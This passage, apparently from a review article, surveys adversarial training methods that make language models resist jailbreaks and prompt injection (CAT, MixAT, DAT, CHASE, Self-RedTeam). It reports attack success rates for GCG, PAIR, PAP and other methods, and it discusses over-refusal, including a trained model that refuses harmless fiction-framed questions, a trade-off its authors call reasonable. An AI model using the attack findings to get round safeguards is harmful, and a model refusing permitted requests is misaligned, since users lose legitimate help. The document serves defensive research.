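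Estimates for text classifiers also suggest a saving far below 299-fold. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated that R2D2 used 4 to 20 times as much compute per training step as CAT, depending on the model. LAT used about 10% less than CAT. LAT's total in the table is therefore lower mainly because it trained for 100 steps, compared with 760 for CAT.

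### Why shifted embeddings might protect against text

CAT trains on vectors that match no text, so it isn't obvious why it works against GCG. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied why, using the same setting as the theorem on short training strings, in which a linear transformer solves regression problems from N example points. They added an embedding matrix W, which the model applies to each point first.

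During training, the attacker may shift the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M examples themselves, before the model embeds them, each by up to ρ. This reproduces the mismatch between training on embeddings and facing attacks on the input. Fu and Wang proved that the worst-case error at test time is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

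The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound. Intuitively, a change of length ρ in the input shifts the embeddings by at most ρ times the largest singular value of W. Every attack on the input is therefore also an attack of limited size on the embeddings, and training on large enough shifts covers it.

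The bound does not show that the model remains useful. In Fu and Wang's solution, the model relies less on the examples as ε grows, and its predictions shrink toward zero. A model that always predicts zero is the regression equivalent of a chat model that refuses everything. The attacker cannot change its predictions, and the bound's O(1) term absorbs its constant error.

The singular values may also change, because training changes the matrix they come from. If training made W much larger, ε would be small relative to σ_min and the radius would hardly matter. Miyato and colleagues prevented this in 2016 by normalizing the embeddings. The theorem also covers only limited changes to existing examples, which are more like a string attack than PAIR's complete rewriting of a request.

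Because the bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small, Fu and Wang added a regulariser to CAT, a penalty on the spread of the singular values:

$$\lambda\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here σ̄ is their mean and λ is the weight of the penalty. They tested it on six chat models with 100 harmful requests, trying each jailbreak prompt five times and averaging the results. Usefulness is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to text-davinci-003's, adjusted for length.

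| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, with regulariser | Usefulness, CAT | Usefulness, with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang concluded that the regulariser improves the trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but the results are mixed. The runs with the regulariser also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for plain CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna became more useful and slightly less robust.

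Varying λ from 0.2 to 1.0 produced no steady trend on Vicuna or Qwen2.5. Fu and Wang suspected that their optimizer, which rescales gradients, cancelled out much of the change. No run keeps the lower loss weight and removes the penalty, so there is little evidence that the penalty itself helps.

### Variants from 2026

CAT and CAPO average the loss over the harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests on which the attack still works may have little influence. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) gave harder requests more weight by making each request's weight proportional to exp(loss/τ). With two requests whose losses are 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 10. In the most effective version, the algorithm recalculates τ for every batch, subject to a limit on how unequal the weights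 can be.

This helped CAPO most. On Mistral, the average attack success rate across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak fell from 44.1% to 20.6%, with almost no change in answers to harmless commands. On Zephyr it fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless commands that the model answered dropped from 97.5% to 47.5%. CAPO's lack of utility data may be a weakness here. The same experiments suggest that CAPO's success on Phi-3-mini was unusual, since Mistral still complied with 67.5% of plain harmful requests after ordinary CAPO training. None of the tests included PAIR.

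He et al. tried to reduce the compute needed for latent adversarial training (LAT). They froze the model and trained only a small low-rank correction to its hidden vectors, which had at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. They also computed the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed. Together these changes cut the compute per step by an average of 29.6% compared with LAT, but they weakened the defence. When Llama 3.1 8B classified film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded 15% of the time after this training, compared with 2% after LAT. They tested only classifiers, so it is unknown whether the method can teach a chat model to refuse.

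Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, objected that targeted attacks keep steering the model toward the same few harmful answers. Their attack has no target answer and instead learns a set of shifts to an early layer that change a later layer by large amounts and in different ways. In an ablation, training on the 64 most dissimilar shifts worked as well as training on all 512, which suggests that the variety of shifts matters more than their number.

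Chen and colleagues measured robustness with StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the answers are rather than counting successes. Qwen2.5 7B trained with their method had an average score of 1.3 under GCG, about four fifths lower than the 6.9 for targeted LAT. The original model scored 49.9. Under TAP, which rewrites requests, their model scored 11.6, about a third lower than the 17.7 for targeted LAT. Their model refused 12.5% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in a benchmark called OR-Bench, while targeted LAT refused 21.5% and the original model 5.6%. Their training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, so the refusal rate may be higher on harmless prompts of a different style.

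## Unseen attacks and needless refusals

*MixAT* compares its own method with R2D2 and CAT. The researchers ran seven attacks (counting the plain request as one) on several trained versions of Zephyr 7B, using the same 40 HarmBench requests. In one attack, PAP, a language model rewords the request using a fixed list of persuasion strategies. The researchers also measured XSTest compliance, the share of XSTest's harmless questions that a model answers.

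| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | At-least-one success rate | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |
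| MixAT with GCG | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 refused about two thirds of the harmless questions and CAT just under half, yet an attacker who tried all seven attacks still succeeded on most of the harmful requests. No single attack succeeded more than 42.5% of the time against CAT, but different attacks worked on different requests, which brought the combined rate to 70%. R2D2's low compliance with harmless questions is consistent with its tendency to refuse requests partly because of their phrasing.

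PAIR's 7.5% success rate against R2D2 is far below the 47.8% that Mazeika and colleagues measured, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 40 requests. The two tests used different requests and probably ran PAIR differently, so a low PAIR success rate in one paper is weak evidence that a model resists reworded requests in general.

### Embedding shifts around paraphrases

CAT's small shifts around the original wording don't reach a thorough paraphrase, so MixAT also searches around paraphrases. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x, the attacker may use any input in

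$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

The algorithm starts from PAP paraphrases in half of the training batches and from the original requests in the other half. It then shifts the embeddings and trains the model as CAT does.

In one control run, training on paraphrases without embedding shifts protected well against PAP but poorly against GCG and human jailbreaks. A second control, DualAT, used both paraphrases and shifts but never on the same prompt. Its at-least-one success rate was 22.5%, compared with 15% for MixAT, a difference of only three requests. XSTest compliance was 47.2% for DualAT and 74.0% for MixAT, which is stronger evidence for combining paraphrases and shifts on the same prompt. The paper's text gives MixAT's at-least-one rate as 12.5% instead of 15%, a difference of one request.

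MixAT trains on PAP paraphrases, so its success against PAP doesn't show how well it resists unseen attacks. PAIR also works by rewording requests, so GCG is the better test, and it still succeeded on 12.5% of requests.

MixAT was far more robust than CAT on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, but refused harmless prompts about as often. Its at-least-one rate was between 7.5% and 25% on these models, while CAT's was between 82.5% and 92.5%. XSTest compliance was only 40% to 47% for MixAT and 42% to 52% for CAT. Zephyr's 74% compliance was the exception.

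Adding some GCG strings to the training closed much of the remaining gap. The researchers used GCG for 10% of the training prompts and ran it for 100 steps, a fifth as many as in testing. This halved the at-least-one rate on Zephyr and lowered it from 25% to 15% on Llama 3 8B. It also raised the estimated cost of training Zephyr on one H200 GPU from $10.60 to $80.20. The paper describes the increase in training time as fivefold, but its measured times show a nearly eightfold increase.

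### Training on too few kinds of prompt

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argued in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that stronger attacks on each training prompt address only part of the problem. A model may have a misleadingly low loss under attack on its training prompts because the attack is too weak to find the worst alteration of each prompt, or because the prompts cover too few of the ways people can ask for something harmful. More gradient steps help with a weak attack, but they don't add past-tense or translated requests to a training set that lacks them.

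Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate more prompts. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily continue a prompt with an answer but can't easily work backwards from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. Hu and colleagues gave one the opening of a harmful answer and had it fill in prompts that might have led to that opening. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the model they wanted to protect. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these prompts, which stayed fixed while the embedding shifts changed.

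They also proved a bound on how far the loss on generated prompts can be from the loss on real ones:

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\eta$$

Here R is the average worst-case loss, M is a limit on the size of the loss, and η measures the average difference between the generated and real prompts for a given harmful answer. The theorem gives little assurance in practice because nobody has measured η, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution that the theorem describes. The training loss also has no fixed limit M, because Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs and the away loss can fall indefinitely.

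The models were tested on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. The attacks included Best-of-N, which tries many random changes to the text of a request, and inpainting, which uses a diffusion model to generate prompts.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At-least-one success rate | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
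| | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| | generated prompts, no shifts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT's large advantage over MixAT comes entirely from inpainting, the strongest attack and the same method that produced DAT's training prompts. On the other attacks, MixAT with GCG did slightly better than DAT on Llama 3 8B and about equally well on Qwen2.5-14B. The results are therefore weak evidence that DAT resists unseen attacks, even though the test requests were new to it.

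The results are more informative about the older methods. MixAT with GCG on Llama 3 8B had an at-least-one rate of 15% in its original test and 77% here, mostly because the new test included an attack that nobody had tried on it. An at-least-one rate is therefore only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

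Training on generated prompts alone, without embedding shifts, gave good protection against inpainting but almost none against Best-of-N, while CAT was weaker against inpainting. This result supports the distinction between the two sources of error. At equal compliance, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted inpainting on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective.

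### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Another way to find new kinds of prompt is to train the attacker too. In *CHASE* (2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, to train a language model to rewrite harmful requests without giving it examples of jailbreaks. They multiplied two scores to get its reward, one for getting a harmful answer and one for how well that answer served the original request. If a rewrite changed the subject and scored 1.0 for the harmful answer but 0.1 for serving the request, it would get a reward of 0.1, whereas averaging the scores would give it 0.55.

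After reinforcement learning alone, the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, refused only 48% of the rewrites that had previously worked. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many answers from this partly trained model and fine-tuned the model on the best refusals, together with ordinary instructions.

They tested the trained model on two sets of 100 requests, using five attacks it had not trained against: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation into less common languages. The average StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The score fell most for AutoDAN, by 51% and 75% on the two sets, and less for PAIR, by 28% and 20%. On JailbreakBench, the model refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after training, so PAIR's score fell there only because the answers were less convincing or less specific. Translated requests became slightly more effective on JailbreakBench,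 where their score rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

To check whether the trained attacker was responsible, they repeated the defender's training with prompts from PAIR. The average cut was then only 28.6%, even though PAIR was no longer an unseen attack for this model. The model resisted PAIR better but did worse on AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. This is good evidence that the kind of training prompt matters, although they compared the trained attacker with only one alternative.

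These results come from a single round, in which the attacker trained only against the original model. After three rounds, with each side training against the other's latest version, the average cut reached 76%.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, updated both sides continuously. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. They described this as a game in which the attacker wants a low reward and the defender a high one:

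$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\; d\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,d)\big]$$

Here π_A and π_D are the attacker's and defender's strategies, a is the attacker's prompt and d is the defender's answer. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal, and possibly more for a safe, helpful answer. Liu and colleagues proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. But the defender could then get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the strategies would not be in equilibrium.

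Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. They stopped training after 200 steps and added rewards for format and for keeping the original intent, which the basic game does not include. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, which can be wrong.

The theorem also does not rule out a defender that refuses everything. If refusal is the best possible answer to some harmful prompt, this defender is in equilibrium with an attacker that always sends that prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore started half of the games from harmless requests. The attacker rewrote some of these to look suspicious, and the defender lost reward for refusing them.

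The trained models still failed often. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. An attack that plans a conversation over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-play, which trains the model against a changing attacker, helped more than similar training on fixed prompts. Jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 74.2% of the time on the original model, 50.5% after training on fixed prompts, and 37.2% after self-play.

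### What the models lose

Robust models keep most of their knowledge but become worse at answering people. The joint test shows this for MixAT:

| Model | XSTest compliance, before → after | MT-Bench, % of maximum | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8% → 74.0% | 61.4 → 54.3 | 56.2% → 55.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% → 40.0% | 73.3 → 55.6 | 60.8% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% → 40.4% | 85.3 → 62.3 | 77.7% → 75.6% |
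| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 47.2% | 85.4 → 70.3 | 81.1% → 80.7% |

MMLU fell by at most 2.1 percentage points, while MT-Bench fell by 7 to 23, so the multiple-choice test again did not measure most of the damage. XSTest scores can be compared only within a paper, because the original Llama 3 8B answered 98% of the questions in *MixAT* but 66% in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

Adding ordinary conversations to the training can recover some of the lost conversational quality. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play alone cut the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4o, from 36.9% to 21.0%. When Liu and colleagues added these conversations, the win rate rose to 38.1%, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks also rose, from 27.2% to 37.2%.

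CHASE lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 7.42 to 5.50 out of ten, with the largest losses in categories that require reasoning. The model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. It answered 96% of those about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of those with a harmless setting such as a game or story. Fictional framing had worked for the attacker, so the defender learned to refuse requests that used it. Markasserithodi and colleagues considered this a reasonable trade-off because many real jailbreaks use role-play, though it would make the model a poor assistant for a novelist.

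Over-refusal on this scale is avoidable. After Self-RedTeam training, the same Llama model answered 94.9% of XSTest's harmless questions, slightly more than before. Liu and colleagues also tried latent adversarial training on the model, after which it answered only 0.4%. A likely reason Self-RedTeam did better than CHASE is that it used harmless requests rewritten to look like attacks, while CHASE's harmless training data consisted of ordinary instructions.

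Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT stores its changes in a small set of added weights, and the researchers multiplied these by factors from 0 to 1.5. Larger factors made Zephyr more robust but more likely to refuse. Factors between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model think longer before refusing. They rewarded it for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. The model scored 0.930 on a measure that combined its resistance to PAIR and GCG with its compliance on three sets of harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 when they rewarded only the safety of the final answer.

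That score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so a model can score fairly high by doing well on only one of them. A model that refused everything would score 0.71. The method also produces harmful text in the reasoning by design, so a developer would have to hide the reasoning from users.

### Use in deployed models

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used adversarial training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red to help the model resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold.

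For jailbreaks, the card refers more broadly to "robustness training". OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its usual filters, and half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The model also did better than earlier ones against unseen attackers that adapt over several turns, and OpenAI reports fewer needless refusals. The results on unseen attacks are encouraging, but the model differs from earlier ones in many other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to adversarial training alone.

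xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) credits "safety training" with greatly improving robustness, a term that could cover many methods. It reports that user jailbreaks succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time.

Outside tests of deployed systems cannot isolate the effects of training either. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field tested on Grok 4.5, and at under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. But these systems combine refusal training with filters on inputs and outputs and with monitors that read the model's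 reasoning, so a system could do well because of its filters even if its model were easy to jailbreak. To measure what adversarial training contributes, a developer would have to test the same system with and without it.
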